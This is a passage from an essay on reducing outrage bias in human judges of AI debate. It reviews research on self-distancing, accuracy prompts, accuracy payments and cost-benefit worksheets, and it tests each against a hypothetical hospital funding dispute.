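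Neither experiment quite matches the judge's position. Participants in both were trying to understand the friend's feelings, whereas a judge would be examining their own anger about someone else's problem at the hospital.

The same distinction matters for the visual form. Kucuktas and St Jacques (2024) report that people feel less emotion when they switch from seeing a memory through their own eyes to seeing it as an observer, but not when they switch the other way. The judge has no memory of standing at Johnny's bedside, so they have no view of the ward through their own eyes to switch from. They could instead picture themselves at the screen, getting angry as they read.

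Moser and colleagues' study gives the best reason to think the calming effect would carry over. Its photographs came from a standard research collection and had no particular connection to the viewers' lives, but using a name still reduced the brain's response to them. The best evidence on verdicts is Bremner's second experiment, in which people judged a stranger. It found a small effect on a question with no verified answer.

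### Questions for an angry judge

A usable instruction should combine the visual and verbal forms, require some writing and direct the judge to their own reaction. The debate software can insert the judge's name, as Gainsburg and colleagues' survey did. For a judge called Maria, the screen might read:

1. Picture Maria reading this debate, as someone across the room would see her.
2. What does Maria feel about each debater? Write two or three sentences, using "Maria" and "she" instead of "I".
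3. Which words or facts caused those feelings?
4. Which of them would still matter to the question if the debater had stated them in neutral language?
5. Reread the evidence on those points, and then vote for the answer it supports.

Maria might write, "Maria is angry with the programme debater. She got angry when she read the word 'monstrous', which is not evidence about infections. She is also angry that the manager took a bribe, which could be a reason to doubt the figures." The fourth question lets her disregard the insult but still consider the bribe. Without that question, she might dismiss everything that made her angry.

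Some judges will ignore the instruction, as many of Gainsburg and colleagues' participants did. The software could check whether the judge's name appears in the answer, though a judge can type a name without thinking differently. Distanced writing is also harder. Bremner's first group of distanced writers rated its ease at 4.04 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for the other writers. The habit also fades without reminders, so the questions should appear in every debate. On days when Grossmann and colleagues' diary writers could write freely, only 16% of the distanced group's references to themselves were in the third person.

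Asking about anger could also prolong it. Philippsen and colleagues' participants became more punitive after thinking about punishment, and people who distance themselves sometimes replay events more. So the answers should be short, and the questions should move quickly from the feeling to the evidence. The software should not ask "What should Maria do?", because people became more self-interested when Gainsburg and colleagues asked them that question, and a judge paid per debate might reasonably decide to finish quickly.

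The questions might also make judges suspicious of any debater who upsets them, much as New Jersey's instruction made jurors doubt both good and bad lineups. Asking about both debaters reduces that risk but does not remove it. All of this applies to human judges, and the same wording would need to be tested separately on language models.

A test should compare three groups of judges: those who answer these questions using their own names, those who answer them using "I", and those who write about the debate with no instruction about pronouns. If the first two groups do equally well, and better than the third, the questions are useful and the names are unnecessary.

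Detecting a calming effect of 0.26 standard deviations would take 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.26)², or about 230 judges per group. Detecting a change in verdicts could take far more. If each standard deviation of anger makes a judge ten percentage points more likely to choose the outraged side, reducing anger by 0.26 standard deviations would change only 2.6 verdicts in 100. Detecting that change would take (2.8 ÷ 0.026)² × 0.5, or about 5,800 judges per group, if judges were otherwise split evenly. The ten-point figure is a guess, but a pilot with 230 judges per group could estimate it and show whether the questions calm judges at all.

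## Reminding judges that accuracy is the goal

An accuracy prompt takes a few seconds and requires no writing, so it is much quicker for a judge than self-distancing. It is also by far the most tested of the four checks, with 33 million people in one trial alone. But most of the experiments measured what people share on social media, which is a different task from judging a debate.

### Why people share headlines they would not believe

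Many people share false news that they could have recognised as false. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, attribute much of this to inattention. Someone scrolling past family photos and cat videos may notice that a headline is funny or flatters their party, and share it without considering whether it is true, even though they would rather not spread falsehoods.

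In the mathematical version of this account, each feature of a post adds to or subtracts from its appeal, depending on how much the person cares about that feature. People can attend to only a few features at once, and the others don't affect the total. Suppose a false headline gains 2 points for supporting someone's party and 1 for being funny, and loses 3 for being false, and that the person can attend to two features. If they notice the party and the joke, the total is +3 and they will probably share it. If they notice the party and the falsehood, the total is −1 and they probably won't. An accuracy prompt makes the second case more likely without changing how much the person cares about truth.

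Several findings support this account. When researchers ask people whether headlines are accurate, the answers depend much more on whether the headlines are true than on which party they favor, but party matters more when they ask other people whether they would share the same headlines. Asking people how funny a headline is, instead of how accurate, has no effect on what they later share. People who get the accuracy prompt are no more likely than others to say that sharing only accurate news is important to them, which suggests that the prompt redirects their attention without changing their values.

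### A typical prompt and its effect

The most common prompt shows people one headline on an unrelated topic and asks, "To the best of your knowledge, is the above headline accurate?" Participants then say how likely they would be to share a series of true and false headlines. Some prompts are more direct. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* told people that most Americans value accuracy, asked them to consider it, and had them rate the false headline "Newborn becomes first to be named an emoji".

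*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 20 experiments with a total of 26,863 people. It covers every eligible experiment that Pennycook and Rand's group ran in the United States between 2017 and 2020, including 11 that were still unpublished. The table shows how willing people were to share headlines, on a scale from 0 to 1.

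| | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment (true minus false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

Discernment rose by 0.040 in these averages. In the meta-analysis, which weights the experiments differently, it rose by 0.038 from a starting point of 0.053. That is a 72% increase, but only about four points on a hundred-point scale. Willingness to share false headlines fell by 10% relative to the unprompted group, and willingness to share true ones did not change significantly. The prompts therefore made people more selective, unlike New Jersey's jury instruction, which made jurors doubt good and bad lineups alike.

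More prompting seems to help. Rating one headline raised discernment by about 60%, and adding further prompts raised it by about 101%, but the two figures come from different sets of experiments. The prompts had no significant effect on people who failed most of the attention checks, roughly a third of those who were given them.

The prompts also worked best on headlines that other people had rated as implausible. Pennycook and Rand infer that a prompt can help only if people can already tell, to some extent, that a claim is false. This seriously limits the prompts' use in AI debate, because the judge usually knows less than the debaters. A reminder might make the hospital judge notice that an infection figure looks absurd, but it can't help them recognize that a plausible figure came from a badly run trial.

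### Smaller effects in other hands

In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) ran a preregistered replication of one of the best-known experiments, which used headlines about COVID-19. They found no significant effect with 701 participants (p = 0.67). As they had planned for that outcome, they recruited more people, and with 1,583 participants the prompt raised discernment by 0.015 on the same 0-to-1 scale (p = 0.017).

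They put the effect at about half its original size. Even that may overstate the result, because the p-value isn't adjusted for testing the data twice. A separate Bayesian analysis found the data only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it did nothing, which is weak evidence that it works. There were also hints that the prompt mainly affected the first few headlines, whereas the meta-analysis found no significant fading over 20 to 30 headlines. FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in the same online atlas of replications, classes the result as mixed.

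Researchers also disagreed about whether prompts work on American conservatives. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and others had argued that the effect was close to zero, and Pennycook and Rand thought otherwise. The two sides then undertook an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on a test and publish the result together. Martel and colleagues (2024) report their results in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, which covers 21 experiments and 27,828 people.

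They analysed the data in 70 ways, varying choices such as how they measured partisanship and whom they excluded. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. In half of them, the size of the effect also differed significantly by partisanship, and the usual single-headline prompt worked better on Democrats than on Republicans, so each camp was partly right. Because the 70 analyses all use the same experiments, they are much weaker evidence than 70 separate studies, but they make it unlikely that the benefit to Republicans came from one convenient choice of method. A judge who already favours one side may gain less from a reminder than a neutral judge, but would probably still gain something.

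Researchers also disagree about whether considering accuracy helps people who share news out of habit. This matters for debate because regular judges may also develop habits. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) had 839 people rate the accuracy of 16 headlines either before or after deciding which to share, and concluded that considering accuracy does not deter habitual sharers. Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025) found that the study's data do not support this conclusion. People who rated accuracy first were more discerning on average, and this benefit did not differ significantly between more and less habitual sharers, which is roughly the result we would expect if everyone had improved by the same amount.

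The report also found that one of the four questions about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading news, and that the paper's "weak" habitual sharers scored below the lowest possible score. Its reviewers decided the study was too unclear to be worth repeating, so they did not collect new data. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious many of the problems are. There is not yet good evidence on whether prompts work less well on habitual sharers.

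### Thirty-three million Facebook users

Surveys only measure what participants say they would share. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two trials that measured what people actually shared, one by a team at Meta and the other by academics.

The Facebook trial randomly assigned 33 million users to see either ordinary advertisements or a few that reminded them about accuracy. Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first reminder reduced the probability of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. Over the full three weeks, during which users saw about three reminders each, the reminders had no detectable effect.

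The Twitter trial used about three reminders a day for at least eight days, chosen from 50 videos so that users would not learn to ignore them. Among 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content, those assigned to see the reminders shared 3.7% less of it. Only about 60% of them saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been larger, and the published estimate is a 6.3% reduction. The effect did not fade during the campaign. A separate experiment on less active users, who had not shared such content recently, found no significant effect.

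These percentages are smaller than those in the surveys, partly because people can scroll past an advertisement. A debate judge would be less likely to miss a message on the voting screen. But the effect lasts about an hour and depends on repetition, which suggests that each debate needs its own reminder and that regular judges should see varied wording.

### When the claim is outrageous

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, suspect that outrage makes accuracy prompts less useful, though it might instead make them more useful. People who share an outrageous story to show loyalty to their group or to take a moral stand are not trying to be accurate, so a reminder about accuracy does little for them. The story can serve those purposes without being true, and if they are later caught sharing a falsehood, they can say they only meant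 that it was "outrageous if true".

In one of their experiments, 730 people were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, whether true or false. In another, 745 people rated the accuracy of such headlines, and outrage did not significantly affect their discernment. The interval around that result includes substantial effects in either direction, so it is only modest evidence that angry people can still recognise the truth when asked. On Facebook, links that drew more angry reactions also drew more shares from people who had not opened them. Other emotional reactions showed the same pattern, so it may have little to do with outrage in particular.

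Pennycook and Rand's results suggest the opposite. Prompts had larger effects on sets of headlines that people shared less discerningly to begin with, and the researchers suggest that emotional or moral content may distract people in those sets. If so, a reminder should help most when a debater uses words such as "monstrous". Neither team tested a prompt separately on outrageous and calm headlines, which would settle the matter.

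Telling people which kind of thinking to use might help. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (2020), Martel, Pennycook and Rand found that people encouraged to rely on emotion believed more false headlines than people encouraged to rely on reason. But if a judge is angry about a bribe, telling them simply to ignore emotion might lead them to ignore the bribe as well.

Warning people about emotional manipulation does not seem to be enough either. In five studies with 7,286 people, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024, *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*) showed some participants a video about emotional manipulation. The video helped them recognise manipulative headlines but not false ones. Adding an accuracy prompt made people better at telling true headlines from false ones, mainly because they believed more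 of the true ones.

This is the most useful result for a debate designer, because the participants were judging whether claims were true, as a judge does. It also suggests that a judge who is only warned about manipulation may learn to spot the transplant debater's manipulative language without checking whether the debater's claims about Johnny's chance of survival are correct.

Warning people that some kinds of claim are usually false is riskier still. *Good news or bad news?* (2025) tested a warning to high-school students that positive content was more likely to be misinformation. The warning caused a relatively large drop in their willingness to share false items, but also a slight drop for true ones. Telling judges that the angrier debater is usually wrong could likewise lead them to rule against that debater in some debates it deserves to win.

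### The judge already has the question

People share false headlines partly because nobody has asked them whether the headlines are true. But a debate judge has been asked who is right, and has spent perhaps half an hour reading arguments about it. On the inattention account, the judge is already paying attention to accuracy, among other things, so a reminder may have little effect.

Research on people asked to judge accuracy supports this concern. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe a meta-analysis of 303 results from 194,438 people, in which people rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 cases. They did so without a reminder because the question already directed them to accuracy. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* compares several interventions across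 30 experiments and finds that accuracy prompts had no significant effect on people's ability to tell true from false or on how suspicious they were. Only about 1,150 of its 30,530 participants received an accuracy prompt, so it could have missed a small benefit.

*Combating misinformation*, a larger comparison, is more encouraging about brief interventions in general. It tested nine of them on 33,233 Americans and found that many different kinds improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. So people who are already asked to judge accuracy can still do better, though a reminder that accuracy matters may not be what helps them.

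A reminder could still help if the judge has stopped answering the original question. The hospital judge starts by asking whether the infection-control programme would save more lives than Johnny's transplant. After several speeches about a dying child and a bribed manager, the judge may instead be asking which side is more decent, without noticing the change. This lapse of attention resembles the one on social media, and a reminder just before the verdict might correct it.

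But a judge may also know that the programme debater has the better evidence and still vote against it to punish it. A reminder would not help then, because the judge is not confused about the question. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders to differentiate news* reports that an accuracy prompt in a simulated newsfeed reduced sharing of false news by 8.8% but did not change which news posts people "liked". A vote cast to show approval of the more decent side may be closer to a like than to a share, so a prompt may not change it either.

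For the hospital debate, a reminder could read:

1. Your task is to decide which answer the evidence supports. People who have behaved badly can still be right.
2. How likely is it that the infection-control programme would prevent eight deaths a year?
3. How likely is it that Johnny would survive for five years after a transplant?

The two questions have the same form as the usual prompt, but they concern claims the judge needs to assess. Asking about only one side's claim could steer the verdict, so the reminder includes a claim from each. It leaves out which debater was more emotional. It also can't help the judge weigh Johnny's life against the lives of future patients, because that part of the question is not a matter of accuracy.

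If the problem is that judges lose sight of accuracy, the reminder should help most in debates where the side that looks worse is right. If judges also vote for that side more often when it is wrong, the reminder has only made them more lenient toward it.

The reminder's effect on verdicts would probably be hard to detect. Even if the four-point rise in discernment carried over fully from sharing to verdicts, accuracy in a balanced set of debates would rise by only two points, because discernment is a gap between two rates and accuracy is an average. Detecting a rise from 65% to 67% correct would take (2.8 ÷ 0.02)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.67 × 0.33), or about 8,800 judges per group with one debate each. A designer could reasonably include the reminder without such a test, since it takes little effort to add, but should not rely on it as the main protection against outrage.

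### Paying for correct verdicts

Paying judges for accuracy gives them a further reason to care about it, whereas a reminder only brings it to mind. The payment could matter for a judge who knows which side has the better evidence but would enjoy punishing it. Social media users earn attention for engaging posts whether or not the posts are accurate, and Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue in *From likes to trusts* that a meaningful reduction in misinformation requires changing those rewards. A flat fee per debate creates a similar problem for judges because it rewards speed, not accuracy.

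Paying people to be accurate has the better record when they judge whether claims are true. In the comparison of 30 experiments, financial incentives significantly improved people's ability to tell true from false without making them more suspicious overall. Media literacy training and similar lessons made people more suspicious but no better at doing so. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes research in which paying people to be accurate also reduced partisan bias, mainly because they accepted more true stories that did not suit their politics. An outraged hospital judge would face a similar task in accepting good evidence from the programme debater.

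Part of that improvement may come from people reporting their beliefs more honestly, not from changes in those beliefs. Without payment, someone might call a true story false to support their party, and a few dollars might get them to answer honestly. The distinction hardly matters for AI debate, because training uses only the judge's verdict.

The main obstacle to paying judges for correct verdicts is that someone has to know the answer first, and debate is meant for questions without an answer key. A designer could mix in some debates with known answers, without telling judges which they are, and pay a bonus for each correct verdict on those. Suppose one debate in ten has a known answer and the bonus is $10. If checking the evidence raised a judge's chance of being right from 65% to 75%, it would earn them an average of 10 cents per debate (0.1 × 0.10 × $10). That is very little for what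 could be ten minutes' work, so the bonus would have to be much larger or the known-answer debates more common.

The known-answer debates must also look like the others, or judges will be careful only when money is at stake. The side that provokes outrage should be right in many of them, because judges who kept earning bonuses by voting against that side would soon learn to do so automatically. Paying judges to agree with one another would not solve the problem, since judges who share the same outrage would earn the bonus for making the same mistake.

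Paying judges for accuracy cannot give them knowledge they lack, and the research on it concerns short news headlines, not long arguments between skilled debaters. Still, payment merits an expensive test more than a reminder does. Detecting a five-point rise in accuracy would take about 1,400 judges per group, and adding a third group that gets both the payment and the reminder would show whether the reminder adds anything when judges are already paid for accuracy.

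## Asking judges to list costs and benefits

A cost-benefit prompt is the only one of the four checks that directly addresses the choice between Johnny and the infection patients. A reminder or bonus for accuracy doesn't help a judge who has the facts right and still has to make that choice. The cost-benefit prompt may also be the most likely to backfire, because the judge is angry that someone weighed a child's life against a budget and now has to do some of the same weighing.

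### A sentence, a worksheet or two columns

The simplest prompt is a one-sentence, open-ended instruction such as "Weigh the consequences of each answer before you vote." The judge decides which consequences to weigh, so an angry judge could think "Johnny dies" and consider nothing else.

A worksheet has fixed rows, and the judge has to fill in every row for both options. That takes longer, but the judge can't leave out the infected patients. In a side-by-side comparison, the software sets out both options using figures from the debate, and the judge only reads them. Whoever chooses the figures then has some influence over the verdict.

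This is a completed worksheet for the hospital debate, with mostly invented figures. The transplant debater gives Johnny an 80% chance of survival with a new liver and 10% without one, so the transplant prevents 0.7 deaths on average. The programme debater puts his chance with a new liver at only 60%, which lowers that figure to 0.5. The programme debater's trial implies eight fewer deaths a year, but the transplant debater says the trial hospital had four times as many infections, so the true figure is two. Both agree that Johnny would gain about 50 years of life and each infection patient about 10.

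| | Fund Johnny's transplant | Fund the infection-control programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Deaths prevented (supporter's figure) | 0.7 | 8 |
| Deaths prevented (opponent's figure) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Years of life gained (supporter's figure) | 35 | 80 |
| Years of life gained (opponent's figure) | 25 | 20 |
| Duties and promises | Johnny is already the hospital's patient | The hospital owes every patient a clean ward |
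| Reasons to doubt the figures | Few children this young have had the operation | The manager took a bribe from the equipment company |

The programme prevents more deaths whichever figures the judge believes, but it may not gain more years of life. If it prevents eight deaths a year, it gains 80 years, more than either estimate for the transplant. If it prevents two, it gains 20, which doesn't exceed either estimate. The comparison in years therefore depends heavily on the disputed infection trial and hardly at all on Johnny's chances. If Johnny gains 35 years, the options are equal when the programme prevents 3.5 deaths a year, since each prevented death gains 10 years. A judge who has worked this out knows which passages to reread, and also knows that no trial can settle whether to count deaths or years.

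The worksheet has no row for an overall score, because people are bad at turning moral judgements into numbers. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) reports that people largely agree on which of two similar wrongs is worse, but not on how to express that in dollars. Mock juries considering the same case sometimes set punitive damages that differed by a factor of 100. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reports that people often base such numbers on how important something seems and ignore how much of it there is. A judge scoring "saves lives" out of ten might write 9 whether the programme saved two people or eight.

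### Not knowing which patient you would be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair rules for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in that society. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned this idea into a short exercise for single decisions. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a sixth into its path. Participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, and said what they would selfishly want. Their chance of living would be 5 in 6 with the push and 1 in 6 without it. They then judged the ordinary dilemma, and approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise.

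The exercise had similar effects on other decisions. In one that resembles the hospital debate, taking one patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims (Suttie, 2019, *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*). In another, $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States, and one randomly chosen participant's answer decided where a real $200 went.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether any exercise involving probabilities would have the same effect. They asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could kill its one passenger to spare nine pedestrians. Some first imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which gives all ten people equal weight, and others imagined a 9 in 10 chance. The first group was more willing to sacrifice the passenger. However, the second group had just considered the crash mainly from the passenger's side,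 which may have made them less willing to do so. The difference between the groups could therefore overstate the effect of the 1 in 10 exercise compared with no exercise.

Two later preregistered experiments by the same team compared the exercise with doing nothing. Participants considered a hospital with one ventilator left, where a 65-year-old had arrived moments before a 25-year-old. The second experiment repeated the first exactly, with 1,256 people in the main analysis. In it, 61% of those who had done the exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of the others (odds ratio 1.40, interval 1.11 to 1.76). Many people seem to have found the exercise confusing. If the groups started out equal in size, about 45% of those assigned the exercise failed a comprehension question, compared with 14% of the other group, which had one question fewer.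 The main analysis left these people out, but including them made almost no difference to the result.

Much of the effect came from older participants. Among those aged 60 or over, 33% favoured the younger patient without the exercise and 62% did after it. The published odds ratios imply that the exercise had little effect on people aged 18 to 30. It seems to have worked here largely by removing self-interest, and a debate judge has no personal stake in Johnny's case. But participants had no personal stake in the footbridge dilemma either, so removing self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

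Bruno and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, also found an effect, but it depended on the order in which people received information. People behind the veil don't always choose the larger total. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports five studies in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI system to follow. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), those who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose helping the worst-off over maximising the total. A judge who sees Johnny as the worst-off person in the story might therefore favour the transplant after reasoning behind the veil.

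Listing costs and benefits might also push judges further apart. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment in which people who stated their moral views behind a veil of ignorance became less selfish, but their judgements of fairness polarised because they had started with different ideals.

In this exercise, a judge of the hospital debate could imagine being Johnny or one of the eight infection patients, with equal odds of being any of the nine. On the supporters' figures, the judge would then have about a 9% chance of surviving if the hospital funded the transplant and about 90% if it funded the programme. Those odds make the programme's benefit look larger than it would to an actual patient. The eight are part of a much larger group, perhaps 10,000 admissions a year, and the programme would cut each admitted patient's risk of death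 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### People who say "never"

Some judges may refuse to weigh costs and benefits because they think no benefit could justify letting a child die. Psychologists use the term "protected value" for a value that someone won't trade for anything. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold such values by asking them for exceptions.

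In the first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. On average, the students called 57% of the actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. For about half of these, they could then think of a benefit that might justify the action, but they withdrew only about 10% of all their "unacceptable" judgments.

In a later online experiment with 63 people, some participants tried to write down a benefit that would justify each of eight actions, some did this for half of the actions, and some for none. Among those who did half, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for the actions they had thought about, but went from 46% to 47% for the other four. People apparently looked for exceptions only for the actions they were asked about. A general instruction to weigh consequences may therefore do little, and a worksheet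 that names the particular issue is more likely to help.

People often kept an absolute answer even after finding an exception to it. In 51 cases, people had given an absolute answer and then had to look for an exception. They found none in 18 cases, found one and gave up the absolute answer in 17, and found one but kept the absolute answer in 16. Most of the exceptions traded one thing for another of the same kind, such as some lives for more lives. Earlier questions in the experiment may have suggested such trades. One was about ending an expensive cancer treatment that cured 100 people a year to pay for a cheaper one that would cure 1,000.

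Absolute values also weakened when the harm became unlikely. Baron and Leshner, who call these protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", asked 49 people about genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as killing someone or wiping out a species. People who had rejected any harm at all still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, compared with about 8% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10.

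The samples were small and mostly students, and the online instructions hinted that people could probably find exceptions if they tried. People who stop saying they would "never" make such a trade may still reject the particular trade they are asked about. A judge might admit that a cure for malaria would justify refusing Johnny's transplant, but still vote for the transplant.

### One case at a time or two together

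People judge a wrong differently when they compare it with another. Sunstein and colleagues gave 1,035 jury-eligible Texans pairs of cases against large companies. In one pair, one company's faulty childproof cap had put a child in hospital, and another company had sold repainted cars as new. Each person judged one case alone, then read the other and compared them. Across three such pairs, the median award for a physical injury was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial loss. Awards for the financial losses did not change significantly.

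Sunstein and colleagues explain this by the comparisons people make without noticing. People who read about a single case compare an injury with other injuries, or a fraud with other frauds. Outrage also depends on such comparisons, so a dinner guest who pushes away the plate and insults the hostess may provoke more indignation than an official whose misconduct does far more damage. Considering unlike cases together corrects for this, but in the experiment it did so by making people more punitive. Side-by-side columns may make a judge more consistent without reducing their outrage.

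The choice of comparison matters too. Sunstein and colleagues advise against simply showing jurors other cases, because someone could easily pick ones that raised or lowered their outrage. The debater arguing for the transplant, for example, could raise the judge's outrage by putting Johnny in a column beside new office furniture. To prevent this, the software can limit the columns to the two answers that the debaters committed to at the start.

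Seeing both outcomes can also make people more willing to accept a sacrifice. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment with trolley dilemmas in which some people read all the consequences of every option and others read only some. The odds of choosing to save five people at the expense of one were nearly 20 times higher with the full description. If half the people chose to save the five without it, about 95% would do so with it. Reviewing the research in *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) also link such choices to whether people can see the situation from both sides. Debaters normally describe both outcomes, so having judges list costs and benefits in two columns would add much less than the full description did in the experiment.

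Columns for costs and benefits could still help a judge who believes that one option harms nobody. In a preregistered experiment with 380 people, 46% chose to destroy one more acre of rainforest when they could have avoided all harm, compared with 78% when some harm was unavoidable. After several speeches about Johnny, the transplant may look harmless, and a row for deaths in the other column makes it harder to see it that way.

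### Anger at the weighing itself

All of this assumes that the judge is willing to list costs and benefits. Readers were more outraged at Robert, the hospital manager, when he agonised over the million dollars. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because *Automatic Norms*, a blog post about the experiment, notes that the 228 participants were split across eight versions of the story, with fewer than 30 readers each. Tetlock and colleagues also found that taboo trade-offs led to moral cleansing, in which people try to reaffirm their own good values. A judge could easily do that by voting for Johnny.

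If judges react the same way to their own pondering, spending ten minutes on a worksheet could make them angrier. Since readers didn't mind Robert pondering a choice between two sick boys, the worksheet should ask about the patients on each side first and the cost later.

Asking for a price is especially risky. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people asked to estimate their children's worth in money find the question itself morally offensive. *What's bad is easy* points out that a badly phrased question can also shut out people who would otherwise have been willing to give their views on a hard choice.

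Jurors have punished companies for weighing lives against costs. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. The jury did so partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of design changes. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 jury-eligible people different versions of a car accident case. Punitive awards were more common when the company had weighed risk against cost, even if its analysis was sound. Awards were higher when the company followed government practice and put a higher value on life, apparently because jurors used that value as a starting point.

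MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds it unsurprising that jurors punish companies for balancing risk against cost after the controversy over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had declined to make safer at a cost of $11 per car. Companies have a motive to skimp on safety, and jurors may have been reacting to that as much as to the cost-benefit analysis itself. Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for such analysis, although the size of the awards depended on how the trial presented it.

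These results apply only loosely to the worksheet, because a debate judge would be doing the analysis rather than reading about someone else's. They apply much better to the programme debater, who has the numbers and may lose votes for seeming to put a price on Johnny. A simple remedy is to make both debaters supply figures for both options on a standard form. Regular judges may also object less to such figures. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found state judges less inclined than jury-eligible citizens to treat any risk at all as unacceptable.

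### Does the worksheet pick the winner?

The transplant debater has a more principled complaint, which is that telling judges to list and weigh consequences seems to assume consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. That would decide the debate in the programme's favour before anyone has argued for it.

The veil research gives this complaint some support. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman regard their findings as further support for consequentialist ethics. Someone who rejects consequentialism could accept every result and conclude that the veil exercise leads people into error. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot accommodate the idea that some goods are of a higher kind and that we should not trade them for lower ones.

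Even counting lives involves a moral judgment. Some egalitarian philosophers hold that a rescuer who can reach either five people or one should toss a coin, so that everyone has an equal chance. Few people agree. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, an overwhelming majority would send the lifeboat to the larger group. A designer who puts "deaths prevented" in the second row has still adopted a moral view, even though it is a popular one.

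The usual reply is that the worksheet can also list rights and duties. If the hospital had promised Johnny a transplant, the judge could list the promise and give it the weight it deserved. Such a worksheet might even be fairer than asking for reasons, which made people more sensitive to moral norms but not reliably more sensitive to consequences.

This reply works for duties that can be outweighed, but not for someone who sees a right as an absolute limit on what the hospital may do. Listing that right in a table implies that enough years of life in another row could make up for violating it. The worksheet can accommodate this view by starting with a question: "Would either option violate a right or duty that no benefit could justify? If so, name it, and say whether the other option would violate it too." A judge who answers yes for only one option can vote without completing the table.

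An outraged judge could abuse this by writing "You can't let a child die" and voting immediately. The second half of the question makes that a little harder, since the infection patients would die as well. The designer could also ask judges to name an exception, as Baron and Leshner did, but it would be unfair to challenge only the judges who believe in absolute rights. Judges who rely on the number of lives saved should also have to name a case where saving more people would be wrong, such as killing a healthy patient to give five others their organs.

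How much the complaint matters depends on the debate question. If the question is which option would save more lives, judges have to count deaths. But if it is what the hospital should do, a worksheet that moves verdicts towards the programme does not necessarily make them better. In that case, the designer has to state the moral standard in the question or accept that judges will apply their own.

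### Neutral and loaded wordings

Small changes of wording can favour either debater.

| Favours the programme | Favours the transplant | More neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Set emotion aside and choose the efficient option. | Would you sacrifice Johnny to save money? | What would happen to patients under each option? |
| How many people would die so that one boy could have a liver? | What is Johnny's life worth in dollars? | What would the hospital buy under each option? |
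| List the deaths that the programme would prevent. | List the duties that the hospital would betray by refusing Johnny. | List the deaths and broken duties that could follow from each option. |

An economist might innocently write "What is Johnny's life worth in dollars?", but the question would probably help the debater arguing for the transplant, because the judge may resent being asked.

Calm wording can also be loaded. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. The story did not mention any lives that Robert would save by spending the million dollars on equipment and salaries, so calling his choice tragic would have excused it. The hospital judge should see the choice as one between patients only if the programme debater has shown that the money would save other patients.

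A tester could compare three groups: judges with no prompt, judges with a worksheet that covers only consequences, and judges whose worksheet starts with the question about rights. Half of each group would read that the programme prevents two deaths a year, and the other half that it prevents eight. A good worksheet should make verdicts depend more on the number of deaths prevented. If it only increases votes for the programme, whichever number judges read, the transplant debater's complaint is justified.

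The tester should also ask how offensive the judges found the instructions. The analysis should include judges who leave rows blank, since they may be the angriest. Detecting an overall shift from 53% to 61%, as in the ventilator experiment, would take (2.8 ÷ 0.08)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.61 × 0.39), or about 600 judges per group. Detecting an eight-point change in the effect of the number of deaths would take about 1,200 judges for each combination of worksheet and number.

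## Putting the checks into a human judge's instructions and timetable

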